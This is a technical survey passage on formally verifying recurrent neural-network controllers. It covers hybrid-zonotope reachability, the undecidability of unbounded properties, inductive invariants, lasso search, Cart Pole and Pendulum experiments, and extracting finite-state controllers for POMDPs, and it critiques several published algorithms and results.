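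For instance, suppose the agent in the running example can start anywhere in the wider interval [−1, 2]. From a negative start, its ReLU outputs zero and it does nothing, so s_3 = s_0. From a positive start, s_3 = −0.25 s_0 as before. The starting states that lead to −0.4 or less now form two separate intervals, [−1, −0.4] and [1.6, 2].

The inputs of the three ReLUs in this run are s_0, s_0 again and s_1, with ranges [−1, 2], [−1, 2] and [−1, 1]. All three are unstable, and their triangles have areas 1, 1 and 0.5. With exact limits, the backward sets are as follows:

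| ReLUs kept exact | Starting states that may lead to s_3 ≤ −0.4 |
|---|---|
| 3 | [−1, −0.4] and [1.6, 2] |
| 2 | [−1, −0.2] and [1.2, 2] |
| 1 or 0 | [−1, 2] |

With two exact ReLUs, only the third has slack, and its output can be as high as (s_1 + 1)/2. This lets s_3 fall to s_0 − (s_0 + 1)/4 from a negative start and to −(0.5 s_0 + 1)/4 from a positive one. These values are −0.4 or less when s_0 ≤ −0.2 or s_0 ≥ 1.2. With no exact ReLUs, the set is convex and must contain both true intervals, so it also contains everything between them, including s_0 = 0, from which the agent never moves.

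When all three are exact, there are eight sign combinations, but only two give more than the single point s_0 = 0. Bird and colleagues describe ways to detect empty combinations and remove redundant binary generators.

The triangle area is a heuristic that ignores how much a ReLU affects the result. A ReLU with a large triangle may have almost no effect on the next state, yet it would take one of the N_b places. Zhang and Xu note that other rankings from the verification literature would fit into their method.

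### The safety condition and its cost

Suppose the starting states and the unsafe states are both hybrid zonotopes and don't overlap. The system is safe up to step T if, at every step up to T, the forward set of the starting states contains no unsafe state. It is also safe if, at every step up to T, the backward set of the unsafe states contains no starting state. Either test can prove safety even with relaxed ReLUs. If all the ReLUs are exact, a failed test means that the system is unsafe.

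Zhang and Xu recommend the forward test for ordinary checks. It needs a state-pair set only for the actual starting states, while the backward test usually begins with a much larger region, where more ReLUs are unstable. If the forward test fails, the backward set shows which starting states are responsible.

Checking whether two hybrid zonotopes overlap is an MILP, so the worst case is still exponential. An exact state-pair set contains much the same information as the recursive encoding by Hosseini and colleagues, with one binary variable for each unstable ReLU. The advantage is that the user can build the set once and reuse it for different starting regions and targets, in either direction. There is no obvious reason to expect it to be faster for checking a single property.

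### The numerical examples

One example uses a network with 10 hidden units, trained to imitate a double integrator (an object whose acceleration the controller sets) together with its controller. Zhang and Xu plot the forward set at step 5 for five values of N_b, and the set shrinks as N_b rises.

The larger example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. Its state consists of two positions and two velocities, and the controller applies a force to each cart every 0.1 seconds. The researchers trained a recurrent network with 4 memory units to imitate the carts and another with 8 to imitate an existing controller. They count the starting state as step 1, so their step 5 comes after four transitions, or 0.4 seconds.

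For a small box of starting states, there were 3 unstable ReLUs at step 2, 5 at step 3, 6 at step 4 and 9 at step 5. By the growth rule, the exact state-pair set at step 5 has 40 continuous generators, 9 binary generators, 27 constraints and at most 512 pieces. The relaxed set with N_b = 2 has 47 continuous generators, 2 binary generators and at most 4 pieces. The plots show the exact sets inside the relaxed ones, as they should be in theory.

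The researchers also chose a small unsafe region and computed the starting states that reach it at step 5. They then combined this backward set with the forward sets that follow from it to describe the unsafe runs. That combination includes sequences that cannot occur, because it allows any state from one step to follow any state from the step before. In the running example, it would combine s_0 = 1.6 with s_1 = 1, although s_1 is always half of s_0. The paper's formal definition of an unsafe sequence excludes such cases, since it requires each state to follow from the last.

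The paper gives no running times and no comparison with other tools. The example is much smaller than the lander, so it is unclear how the method would perform on an agent of that size.

### What the method assumes

Both the environment and the controller must be recurrent networks with ReLU activations. As with the 2019 pendulum, the guarantees therefore cover a network trained to imitate the environment, and the paper gives no bound on that network's error.

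The network that models the carts may be a poor match for them. In the formulas, it receives only the two forces and its memory starts at zero, so its first prediction can depend on the carts' positions only through those forces. To reach the unsafe region in 0.4 seconds, the first cart would have to travel at least 0.9 units, an average speed of at least 2.25, although its speed is at most 0.5 at the start and at most 0.12 on arrival. Strong enough forces could do this, but the result is worth checking against the original equations. The formulas also apply a ReLU to the output, which rules out negative states, yet the unsafe region requires a negative velocity. The code must therefore differ from the formulas, perhaps by using a linear output layer.

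The backward set also depends on the zero starting memory. In the running example, the set is [1.6, 2] for h_0 = 0. With h_0 = 1, s_3 would be −0.25 s_0 − 0.125, and every start in [1.1, 2] would lead to −0.4 or less. An operator who sees s = 1.3 in the middle of a run therefore can't conclude from [1.6, 2] that the next three steps are safe. Zhang and Xu say the method extends easily to other starting memories, but the user would still have to specify them.

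Finally, the system has no disturbance, whereas Hosseini and colleagues can handle systems that have one. Hybrid zonotopes could probably represent a bounded disturbance, since Bird and colleagues show that the Minkowski sum of two hybrid zonotopes is another hybrid zonotope. The backward set would then contain the states from which the system might reach the target, not only those from which it certainly does.

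### LSTM and GRU controllers

Zhang and Xu write that their method extends easily to other activation functions by enclosing each function's graph in a hybrid zonotope. That would handle the activation functions in an LSTM or a GRU, but not the elementwise products.

Ko and colleagues enclose each product between two planes, which they find by numerical optimisation. These bounds can be loose. For example, if a gate g and a value z both lie between 0 and 1, their product gz lies between the planes g + z − 1 and (g + z)/2. At g = z = 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the planes allow anything from 0 to 0.5. Narrower ranges for g and z permit tighter planes.

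Star-set methods now also handle gated networks. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a tool that over-approximates LSTM and GRU layers with compactly stored stars. They tested it on networks that recognise handwritten digits, over two time steps. In its most precise setting, the tool proved robustness in the most cases. The bound-propagation tool auto_LiRPA proved as many for small changes to the input but fewer for larger ones, and POPQORN proved the fewest.

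All of these tests are on classifiers. The tool's closed-loop part handles feed-forward controllers in linear environments, and its developers leave the temporal behaviour of recurrent networks to future work. A closed-loop method for gated agents could combine the two approaches, using planes or stars to bound the gates and shared variables to keep each memory matched with its state. The approximation error from every gate would still carry over to the next step.

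## What can be proved for all time?

The guarantees so far cover a fixed number of steps, and raising that number still leaves a limit. A proof for all time must cover infinitely many steps at once. Such proofs exist for some agents, but no algorithm can settle the question for every agent.

### What bounded checks cost

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct answer. Bounded properties are decidable because k steps of a linearly definable system produce a finite list of linear constraints. Hosseini and colleagues prove decidability for every bounded formula of linear temporal logic, including for agents with memory in non-deterministic environments.

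Akintunde and colleagues (2021) show that, for feed-forward agents in non-deterministic environments, checking that no run becomes unsafe within k steps is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a single unsafe run refutes the property, and a computer can check a given run quickly.

Bounded CTL is harder because it mixes "in every run" with "in some run". For example, to refute the claim that some run takes the agent on the ice to the goal in ten steps, a solver has to show that every run misses the goal. The encoding therefore needs a copy of the constraints for every branch. With three possible results per action, ten steps give 3^10 = 59,049 branches.

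Akintunde and colleagues prove that verification against bounded CTL is PSPACE-hard and in coNExpTime. The lower bound means the problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The upper bound means a computer can check a proposed refutation in exponential time. Both bounds also apply to recurrent ReLU agents. The lower bound carries over because feed-forward agents are a special case of recurrent ones, and the upper bound carries over because a recurrent agent can be treated as feed-forward if its hidden state is included in the environment's state.

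### Why no algorithm settles every unbounded property

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program eventually stops. A ReLU network that repeatedly receives its own output can simulate any program, so some questions about its distant future are instances of the halting problem.

The simulation stores a row of bits, the program's memory tape, in a single number. In base 4, the digit 1 stands for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The bits 1, 0, 1 become 0.313 in base 4, which is x = 0.859375 in ordinary decimals. The formula

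ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3)

reads the first bit. Here it gives 1.4375 − 0.4375 = 1. To delete that bit, the network computes 4x − 3 = 0.4375, which is 0.13 in base 4 and stands for the remaining bits 0, 1. Numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and those that start with 3 lie between 0.75 and 1. The gap matters because a ReLU network's output can't jump. It can only climb from 0 to 1 over some distance, and here it does so between 0.5 and 0.75, where no valid tape lies.

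This encoding goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag (1991). *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that a network with only four neurons per layer can run the whole simulation. One number holds the tape to the left of the current position, a second holds the program's current state and the rest of the tape, a third is working space, and the fourth is an error flag. The flag is needed because verifiers check whole regions of starting states, and most numbers in such a region are not valid tapes. For example, 0.6 is invalid because its first base-4 digit is 2. An invalid start could reach the target by accident, so the flag turns positive when the simulation reads an invalid digit, and it never returns to zero afterwards. The target region includes only states whose flag is zero.

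How hard it is to decide whether such a network reaches a target depends on the time limit. If running time is measured against the number of steps allowed, the problem is NP-complete. If it is measured against the number of digits needed to write the limit, so that a limit of 1,000,000 steps counts as seven, the problem is NEXP-complete and no polynomial-time algorithm exists. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, even from a single starting state.

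A recurrent agent is in this position if its environment returns each action as the next observation. Hosseini and colleagues use this environment to prove that no algorithm can decide every unbounded property of recurrent agents.

Akintunde and colleagues had already given an undecidability proof for feed-forward agents in 2021. They store the tape in base 10 with the digits 0, 1 and 2, and read the first digit by multiplying by 10 and rounding down. In a footnote, Hosseini and colleagues object that rounding down produces a jump, which no ReLU network can reproduce. This is correct for the full range from 0 to 3, where the 2021 paper claims its small rounding network works. But the proof needs the network only for numbers that encode a tape, which after the multiplication lie in the intervals 0 to 0.23, 1 to 1.23 and 2 to 2.23. The network's output can rise gradually in the gaps between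 these intervals, so the proof appears to hold.

No algorithm can prove every true "always" property, but this doesn't rule out a proof for a particular agent. If "always P" is false, some run breaks P after finitely many steps, so bounded checks over one step, then two, and so on will eventually find it. These checks never end if "always P" is true, so they can't prove it.

The simulation also depends on exact arithmetic. Each base-4 digit takes two bits, so a single-precision number, with 24 significant bits, can hold only about 12 cells of tape. The network must also spread nearby numbers apart, since reading a cell multiplies the number by 4. Bournez and colleagues believe the problem becomes easier for networks that never increase the distance between two points, but they leave this open.

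### Inductive invariants

The standard way to prove an "always" property is to find an inductive invariant, a set of states that the system can never leave. As Zhou and Tripakis (2023) set out in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, the set has to meet three conditions:

1. It contains every initial state.
2. From any state in the set, every possible next state is also in the set.
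3. Every state in the set is safe.

Together these cover all future time, although checking them involves only a single step of the system.

For the agent that pushes s past zero, the requirement is that s is always at least −0.5. The set of all states with s ≥ −0.5 fails the second condition because it allows any value of the memory h. With s = −0.5 and h = 4, the agent's next action would be 1.5 and s would fall to −1.25. Separate limits on s and h also fail. Real runs reach s = −0.5 and h = 2, though never together, so any such limits must also allow the pair (−0.5, 2), from which s falls to −0.75.

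A set that links the two numbers works. Let it contain all pairs (s, h) with

s ≥ −0.5, 0 ≤ h ≤ 2, 2s + h ≤ 4, h ≤ 2 + 2s.

These inequalities describe a pentagon. The last one does most of the work, since it limits the memory to at most 1 when s = −0.5. The system moves the corners as follows:

(2, 0) → (1, 2) → (0, 2) → (−0.5, 1) → (−0.5, 0) → (−0.5, 0).

We can extend this to the other points by cutting the pentagon along the line where the ReLU's input is zero. The cut runs from (−0.5, 1) to (0, 0), and the update leaves (0, 0) in place. The update is linear on each piece, so a point between the corners moves to a point between their new positions, which is still in the pentagon. The pentagon also contains every initial state, so s never falls below −0.5.

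Finding such a set is the hard part. One can draw it when there are only two variables, but for an agent with 32 hidden units the set lies in a space of more than 32 dimensions.

### Recurrent networks outside a loop

Jacoby and colleagues automatically search for invariants of networks without an environment. One of their examples is a network that adds each input to its memory, applies a ReLU and outputs the result. The inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps.

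Jacoby and colleagues keep one copy of the network instead of unrolling it, turn the memory into an ordinary input m, and add the step number t as another input. They assume m ≤ 3(t − 1). A feed-forward verifier confirms that this is an invariant, since the memory is 0 at step 1 and grows by at most 3 per step. The output is then at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, or 15 at step 5, so it can't reach 16. The resulting network has only one more neuron than the original, however many steps the question covers.

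Zhang and Xu's tool generates candidate invariants from a template and adjusts them when a check fails. Its bounds on the network's memory can be too loose to determine whether a property holds, which they describe as a tradeoff for scaling better than unrolling.

Despite the invariant, the result isn't a proof for all time, because every query in this framework covers a finite number of steps and the bound in the example grows with t. At step 6, the output can actually reach 18.

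Limits that hold for ever are possible when the memory fades. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study networks that read text of any length. In Mamba and in minGRU, a simplified GRU, each entry of the memory follows

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + u_t,

where a_t is at least 0 and less than 1, and both a_t and u_t depend on recent inputs but not on the memory. If a_t is at most 0.5 and u_t lies between 0 and 1, a memory that starts at 0 stays between 0 and 2 for ever, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. For networks with several layers, the researchers derive limits that cover any number of repetitions of a passage, even if the words in each repetition vary within set ranges.

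Separate limits on each entry of the memory can fail when the entries affect each other. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, each step rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of about 0.85. The true values stay small, but the interval limits grow by a factor approaching 1.2 per step. The pair (s, h) in the running example also turns as it moves from (2, 0) to (1, 2), (0, 2) and (−0.5, 1), which helps explain why separate limits fail there. Xie and Alanwar also construct an LSTM with two hidden units whose interval limits settle at a width of at least 0.94 however little its inputs vary, even though the true range of its memory shrinks with that variation.

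All these results start from a known range of inputs, which a proof about a closed loop would have to establish as well.

### Is the safe set itself inductive?

In 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio gave the first method for proving "always" properties of recurrent agents in a loop. It assumes that the environment has stayed in the safe set C so far and collects every action that the agent could take after any sequence of observations from C. It then checks whether each of these actions, taken in any state in C, keeps the environment in C. If so, and if every run starts in C, no run can ever leave. (The printed algorithm doesn't check the starting states.)

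For the running example, let C be the interval [−0.5, 2]. An agent that observed s = 2 at every step would have memories of 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, approaching 4. Its actions equal its memories, so the test has to cover actions up to almost 4. From s = −0.5, such an action would push the state almost to −2.5, which is outside C, so the test fails. But in an actual run, the memory is 1 or 0 whenever s = −0.5, and the agent's next action is 0. The test is inconclusive because it includes memories that never occur in those states. The printed algorithm returns "false" here, which has to mean "unknown", since the property is true.

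The test also doesn't account for which state leads to which action. From any start in [0, 2], the agent without memory halves s at each step and stays in that interval. The test fails again, however, because it combines s = 0 with an action of 2, which the agent takes only at s = 2. It succeeds only when every action the agent might take is safe in every state. This condition would hold on [−0.5, 2] if the environment followed s_(t+1) = 0.5 s_t − 0.05 a_t, because the state would shrink without any action and the actions would have little effect.

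Zhou and Tripakis describe the same problem for controllers without memory. In their example, a counter runs from 0 to 3, and at each step a network either adds one (output −1) or resets the counter to zero (output 1). The network resets it only at 3. If a verifier records only that the output is −1 or 1, it has to allow for the network adding one at 3, which would take the counter to 4.

They solve this by dividing the candidate invariant into pieces. For each piece, a network verifier computes what the network can output there, and a separate solver checks that the environment then stays inside the invariant. If the check fails for a piece, the algorithm either proves that the candidate is not inductive or divides the piece further. In their case studies, this took seconds for networks with two layers of 1,024 neurons. Checking the network and the environment together ran for more than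 an hour in every test with layers of more than 56 neurons.

The user has to supply the candidate, and the controllers are feed-forward. For a recurrent agent, the candidate would also have to describe the memory, as the pentagon does.

### Growing and shrinking sets

Hosseini and colleagues' 2025 method needs no candidate. It searches for an invariant in two ways at once.

The minimal invariant is the set of all states that the system can reach. The algorithm starts from the initial states and initial memories and computes the set of states reachable at each step. If a set contains no new states, the system can reach no others, and the union of the sets so far is an invariant. If any set contains an unsafe state, the property is false.

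In the running example, the complete states (s, h) are as follows.

| Step | Complete state | New states? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (s_0, 0) | Yes |
| 1 | (0.5 s_0, s_0) | Yes |
| 2 | (0, s_0) | Yes |
| 3 | (−0.25 s_0, 0.5 s_0) | Yes |
| 4 | (−0.25 s_0, 0) | Yes |
| 5 | (−0.25 s_0, 0) | No |

From step 4 on, the memory is empty and the agent does nothing. Step 5 adds no new states, so the states from steps 0 to 4 form the minimal invariant. Since s_0 is at most 2, these states all satisfy s ≥ −0.5, so the property holds for all time.

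The search for a maximal invariant starts with every conceivable state and memory and computes which remain possible after one step, two steps and so on. Suppose that x starts anywhere between −4 and 4 and halves at each step. After two steps it must lie between −1 and 1. If a bounded check shows that runs from the actual initial states also stay within these limits during the first two steps, they stay within them for ever.

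This doesn't work for the running example. From s = −10 with an empty memory, the agent does nothing, so s = −10 remains possible after any number of steps. No run starts there, but the search considers every state.

Both searches can also miss simple proofs. When the agent without memory starts between 1 and 2, s lies between 0.5 and 1 after one step, between 0.25 and 0.5 after two, and so on. Every step adds new states, so the search for a minimal invariant never ends. The search for a maximal invariant fails because negative states stay where they are. Yet the set s ≥ 0 is an inductive invariant, and checking a single step is enough to prove it. The algorithm stops after a number of steps chosen by the user and returns "unknown".

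The printed algorithm checks for unsafe states only from step 1, so it can miss an unsafe initial state, but this is easy to fix. Testing whether a reachable set adds new states is harder. At step 5, for example, the test must determine whether every reachable state could also be reached earlier. An MILP solver looks for one solution, so a single MILP doesn't directly express this "for every ... there exists" condition, and the paper gives no encoding for it. The test is simple with bound propagation because each set is a box, but in the running example the boxes keep growing and soon include unsafe states.

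### Lassos

An "eventually" property fails only if some run never reaches its target. A finite piece of a run can prove such a failure only if it returns to an earlier complete state, because the run can then repeat the same loop forever. Such a run is called a lasso.

Take the property "eventually s < −0.3". From s_0 = 1, the running example passes through

(1, 0), (0.5, 1), (0, 1), (−0.25, 0.5), (−0.25, 0), (−0.25, 0).

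The last two complete states are equal, so the run stays at −0.25 and the property is false. The environment's state repeats one step earlier, but the memory is still changing at that point.

The search needs exact reachable sets, since an over-approximation could contain a repeated state that occurs in no real run. Even with exact sets, Hosseini and colleagues' algorithm is wrong in both the conference proceedings and the longer online version. At each step, it keeps the reachable states that have not met the target, and it returns "false" if this set overlaps one from an earlier step. But two different runs can pass through the same state at different times without either run repeating a state.

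For example, suppose a system starts in state a or b, moves from a to b, from b to c and from c to d, and must eventually reach d. The set of possible states is {a, b} at step 0 and {b, c} at step 1. Both sets contain b, so the algorithm returns "false", although every run reaches d. The same happens with the agent without memory when s starts anywhere from 1 to 2 and lies between 0.5 and 1 after one step. Both sets contain s = 1, so the algorithm returns "false" for "eventually s < 0.3", although every run satisfies it within three steps.

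The accompanying proof contains the same mistake. It takes a state that both sets contain and assumes that one run visits it twice. The recursive MILP has variables for every step of a single run, so the mistake is easy to correct there by adding a constraint that the state and memory at step t equal those at some earlier step. The researchers' code may already do this.

Memory makes accidental overlaps less likely, because the sets must also share a hidden state. With the recurrent agent, s = 1 is possible at both step 0 and step 1, but the memory is 0 in one case and 2 in the other. Memory also makes true lassos rarer. For example, a pendulum that swings forever without reaching the top may never return to exactly the same position, speed and memory.

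The table shows what each method can establish, according to Hosseini and colleagues. Each can also end without an answer.

| Method | Always P | Eventually P | P until Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded checks | Refute | Prove | Prove or refute |
| Lasso search | – | Refute | Refute |
| Inductive invariants | Prove | Refute | Refute |

An invariant refutes "eventually P" by proving that P never holds. The only method in the table that can prove "eventually P" is a bounded check, which must find a fixed number of steps within which every run reaches P.

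### The Cart Pole experiment

Hosseini and colleagues tested the search for invariants on Cart Pole, in which an agent balances a hinged pole by pushing the cart below it to the left or right. The agent observes the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds. It was required to always keep the angle at or below a limit and the cart within 1 unit of the centre. The search covered at most nine steps and had the same 10,000-second time limit as for the lander.

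| Agent | π/40 | π/30 | π/20 | π/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 units | 2.7 s, step 2 | 2.3 s, step 1 | 2.0 s, step 1 | 2.3 s, step 1 |
| One layer of 32 units | 41.3 s, step 3, minimal invariant | Over the limit | 7,571.2 s, step 8 | Over the limit |
| Two layers of 16 units | 9.8 s, step 1, maximal invariant | 5.3 s, step 1, maximal invariant | 9.3 s, step 1, maximal invariant | 11.7 s, step 2, minimal invariant |

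The agent with one layer of 16 units fails every test. The two-layer agent passes them all, and the researchers conclude that it keeps the pole balanced indefinitely.

The printed requirement is weaker than that. It limits the angle on only one side (θ ≤ ε, not |θ| ≤ ε), so a pole that falls the other way doesn't violate it unless the cart also strays too far. The paper also gives the upright starting angle as π/2, which is outside its stated range of −2π/15 to 2π/15. A pole starting at π/2 would violate the requirement immediately, so the intended angle is presumably 0.

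Several results also conflict with the printed algorithm. An invariant that keeps the angle at or below π/40 keeps it below the larger limits too, so the proof for the 32-unit agent should have settled all four tests at step 3, but two of them ran out of time and one took more than two hours. For the agent with one layer of 16 units, any violation of the π/30 requirement after one step also violates the π/40 requirement, so the π/40 test should have failed at step 1, not step 2.

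The maximal invariants are the hardest results to explain. In the printed algorithm, finding one at step 1 means that every possible state is safe. But the paper lets the cart's position range from −4.8 to 4.8, and the requirement allows only −1 to 1, so some possible states are unsafe. The code may use a smaller state space or a different test. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the table is weak evidence that the two-layer agent is safe for all time.

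### The Pendulum experiment

The researchers tried the lasso search on a pendulum that starts in an uncertain position and has to swing upright. The agent observes the position of the free end but not its speed. The property to check was that the free end eventually reaches a height of 1 − ε, where 1 is fully upright. The researchers used bounded checks to prove this and lassos to refute it, with a limit of 20 steps. The table gives the time and the step at which each search ended.

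| Agent | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 10 units | 60 s, step 15 | 32 s, step 13 | 86 s, step 19 | 183 s, step 20 |
| One layer of 20 units | 2,156 s, step 19 | 6,903 s, step 20 | 5,314 s, step 20 | 6,012 s, step 20 |
| Two layers of 10 units | 8,626 s, step 18 | Over the limit | Over the limit | Over the limit |

Bound propagation alone settled none of these cases, so all of them needed the MILP solver. Increasing the single layer from 10 to 20 units made the search take about 30 to 220 times as long. The researchers rate the 10-unit agent as the worst of the three.

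The steps in the 10-unit row are inconsistent. If the search at ε = 0.10 ended at step 13 because it found a lasso, the same lasso should have ended the search at ε = 0.05 by step 13, not step 19, since a run that never reaches a height of 0.90 never reaches 0.95 either. If it ended because every run had reached 0.90, every run had also reached 0.85 by then, so the search at ε = 0.15 should have ended by step 13, not step 15. The code may not stop at the first step that gives an answer. Any "false" verdict also depends on whether the code looks for a single repeating run or, like the printed algorithm, for overlapping sets.

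## Can a recurrent agent be replaced by a finite-state machine?

No algorithm can decide every "always" property of a recurrent agent. But if the agent's memory and its environment had only finitely many states, ordinary model checkers could decide whether such properties hold for all time. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) therefore trains a recurrent agent, extracts a finite-state controller from it and verifies the controller. A finite-state controller is an agent whose memory takes only finitely many values, called memory nodes.

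Carr, Jansen and colleagues designed the controller's memory by hand in an earlier version, *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). Carr, Jansen and Topcu first extracted the memory from the network automatically in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020).

### Environments with probabilities

The environment here is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has finitely many states and actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and an observation for each state. The agent receives only the observation. Because transitions have probabilities, the requirement can be that the agent succeeds with probability 0.9, for example, instead of in every run.

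Suppose a robot has to pass two junctions that look identical. It must turn left at the first and right at the second, and a wrong turn drops it into a pit. At each step, its wheels have a 10% chance of slipping, which leaves it where it is, and it can't detect the slip. The robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.9.

With one memory node, the robot has to treat both junctions alike. If it turns left with probability p, it reaches the goal with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The robot can do better with two nodes. At node 0 it turns left and moves to node 1, and at node 1 it turns right and stays at node 1.

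The controller and the environment together form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities and has no choices left to make. Each state of the chain is a pair (s, n) of an environment state and a memory node. The probability of moving from (s, n) to (s', n') is

Σ_a α(a | n, z) T(s' | s, a) δ(n' | n, z, a),

where z is the observation in s, α gives the controller's action probabilities, T the environment's transition probabilities and δ the probabilities of the next node. For the robot, the chain is as follows.

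| From | To |
|---|---|
| (first junction, 0) | (second junction, 1) with 0.9; (first junction, 1) with 0.1 |
| (second junction, 1) | Goal with 0.9; same pair with 0.1 |
| (first junction, 1) | Pit with 0.9; same pair with 0.1 |

Let x be the probability of reaching the goal from the second row and y the probability from the third. Then x = 0.9 + 0.1x, so x = 1, and y = 0.1y, so y = 0. From the start, the probability is 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9, which just meets the requirement. This calculation covers runs of every length, however many times the wheels slip. No controller can do better, because the robot can't detect whether its first turn worked.

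Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm solve equations like these for very large chains. For a more complicated temporal formula, they first build an automaton that tracks how much of the formula a run has satisfied, and add the automaton's state to each pair.

Checking whether a controller meets a given requirement is much easier than finding one that does. No algorithm can always determine whether a POMDP has such a controller, so Carr and colleagues use the network to generate candidates. Their method is sound, since the model checker verifies each candidate, but it can fail to find a suitable controller even when one exists.

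### From hidden states to codes

Carr and colleagues use an LSTM, which the exact MILP methods can't handle. Extraction avoids this problem because it only requires running the network, not expressing it as constraints.

To train the LSTM, the researchers first compute a good policy for an agent that sees the full state. They run this expert policy, record the observations and actions, and train the network to imitate it. The expert never needs to gather information, so the network doesn't learn to do so. In RockSample, a simulated Mars rover can check whether a rock is worth drilling. The expert already has this information and never checks, so the researchers had to force the rover to check the nearest rock from time to time.

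The next step is to insert a quantised bottleneck, a small network from *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018). Its encoder compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, and its decoder is trained to reconstruct the original hidden state from them. Koul and colleagues train the bottleneck on hidden states recorded while the agent runs, then insert it where the agent passes its hidden state from one step to the next. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the training, so they compute the gradients as if rounding changed nothing. If the agent then performs worse, they train the combined network to match the original agent's action probabilities.

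Each combination of rounded numbers is a code, and there are 3^B possible codes for B numbers. Carr and colleagues run the modified network in the POMDP and turn each code it visits into a memory node. They record which node follows each node for a given action and observation, and take the action probabilities from the network's output layer.

### When the controller fails

The model checker computes the probability of success from every pair of state and node. The pairs from which it is too low are called critical, and together they form the counterexample. The cause may be a poorly trained network or a controller with too little memory. To decide between them, Carr and colleagues measure the entropy of the controller's action probabilities μ,

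H(μ) = −Σ_a μ(a) log μ(a),

with the number of actions as the base of the logarithm. Entropy is 0 when the controller always picks the same action and 1 when it picks all actions equally often. If the average over the critical pairs is above a threshold such as 0.5, they assume that the network is guessing and train it on new runs that start from the critical states. Otherwise they allow more memory and extract again.

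For example, a robot with a one-node controller that always turns left never reaches the goal. Both junctions are critical and the entropy is 0, so the method adds memory.

The new training runs come from an adjusted expert. For each group of states that look alike, a linear program finds the single set of action probabilities that gives the best worst-case result across the group. The expert then acts a little more like an agent that can't tell those states apart.

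### The experiments

The main tests use square grids. In Navigation, the agent has to reach a target without hitting fixed obstacles or a moving one. In Slippery, it has to travel back and forth between two places forever without hitting an obstacle, although its moves sometimes go sideways. The researchers compared their controllers with those from PRISM-POMDP, a solver that uses no neural network, with limits of 12 GB of memory and 100,000 seconds. The table gives the probability of success and the time taken.

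| Task | Grid | PRISM-POMDP | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 4 × 4 | At least 0.93, 1,035 s | 0.92, 160 s |
| Navigation | 5 × 5 | Out of memory | 0.95, 312 s |
| Navigation | 10 × 10 | Out of memory | 0.85, 2,561 s |
| Navigation | 20 × 20 | Out of memory | 0.98, 8,173 s |
| Navigation | 30 × 30 | Out of memory | 0.97, 61,350 s |
| Navigation | 40 × 40 | Out of memory | Over the time limit |
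| Slippery | 4 × 4 | 0.90, 5 s | 0.80, 180 s |
| Slippery | 5 × 5 | 0.93, 83 s | 0.89, 213 s |
| Slippery | 10 × 10 | Out of memory | 0.98, 281 s |

(The 2020 paper gives 0.90 for Navigation on the 10 × 10 grid, with exactly the same running time, so one of the two values is probably a misprint.)

The 30 × 30 task has about 4 million states by the researchers' count, roughly 3,700 times as many as the largest Navigation task that PRISM-POMDP completed. For the two largest grids they solved, they trained the network on data from a 10 × 10 grid. Verification was quick on small tasks. On the 5 × 5 grid, it took 2 of the 312 seconds, while training took 206. The 40 × 40 grid timed out mainly because building and checking the Markov chain took too long.

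Automatic extraction also improved on memory designed by hand. On a 25 × 25 grid where the agent sees its position only at the goal, the extracted controller had an expected cost of 35, compared with 531 for the handmade one. Extra memory beyond about six to eight nodes helped little.

Carr and colleagues report that their controllers come within 2% of the optimum, which is true for some of the small tasks, but their tables also show larger gaps. On the 4 × 4 Slippery grid, the extracted controller succeeds with probability 0.80, while the best possible is 0.90. Building the formula's automaton into the training raised the controller's probability to 0.85. On a RockSample task with five rocks, the controller earned a reward of 15.00, compared with 19.23 for the solver SolvePOMDP.

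### What the proof says about the network

The proof applies to the extracted controller, and Carr and colleagues write that its guarantees "do not directly carry over" to the network. The robot example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the robot's network has a one-number memory that starts at 0, becomes 1 after the first step, then fades to 0.6 and 0.36 before returning to 1 and repeating the cycle. The robot turns left when the memory is below 0.5 and right otherwise. A bottleneck that rounds the memory to 0 or 1 at every step turns 0.6 back into 1, so the memory stays at 1 after the first step, which gives the two-node controller above.

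The network and the controller make the same first three turns, and 99% of runs end by then. In the rest, the network turns left on the fourth step, which usually takes it into the pit if it is at the second junction. Its overall probability of success is 0.893, just below the required 0.9, which the controller meets. But a hundred simulated runs would have a 37% chance of showing no difference between the two.

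In the Atari game Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. Koul and colleagues found that the original network did this but the extracted machine did not, because the bottleneck had reconstructed the hidden state badly in this rare but important situation. The machine scored at most 423, against 773 for the network.

The simplest way to make the guarantee apply is to deploy the controller instead of the network. The controller is a lookup table, so it is easy to run, and the verified result already includes any loss of performance.

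Another option is to deploy the network with the bottleneck still in place. If its entire memory passes through the bottleneck and there are finitely many observations, every possible transition can be listed by running the network once for each combination of code and observation. Apart from rounding errors, that list describes the deployed agent exactly. Carr and colleagues instead build their table from sampled runs, which can miss rare transitions. They also mention that the same code, action and observation may lead to different next codes, which can't happen if the entire memory passes through the bottleneck.

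Keeping the original network would require proving that it gives the same action probabilities as the controller after every history that can occur. This would mean verifying a recurrent network over unlimited time, which extraction was meant to avoid.

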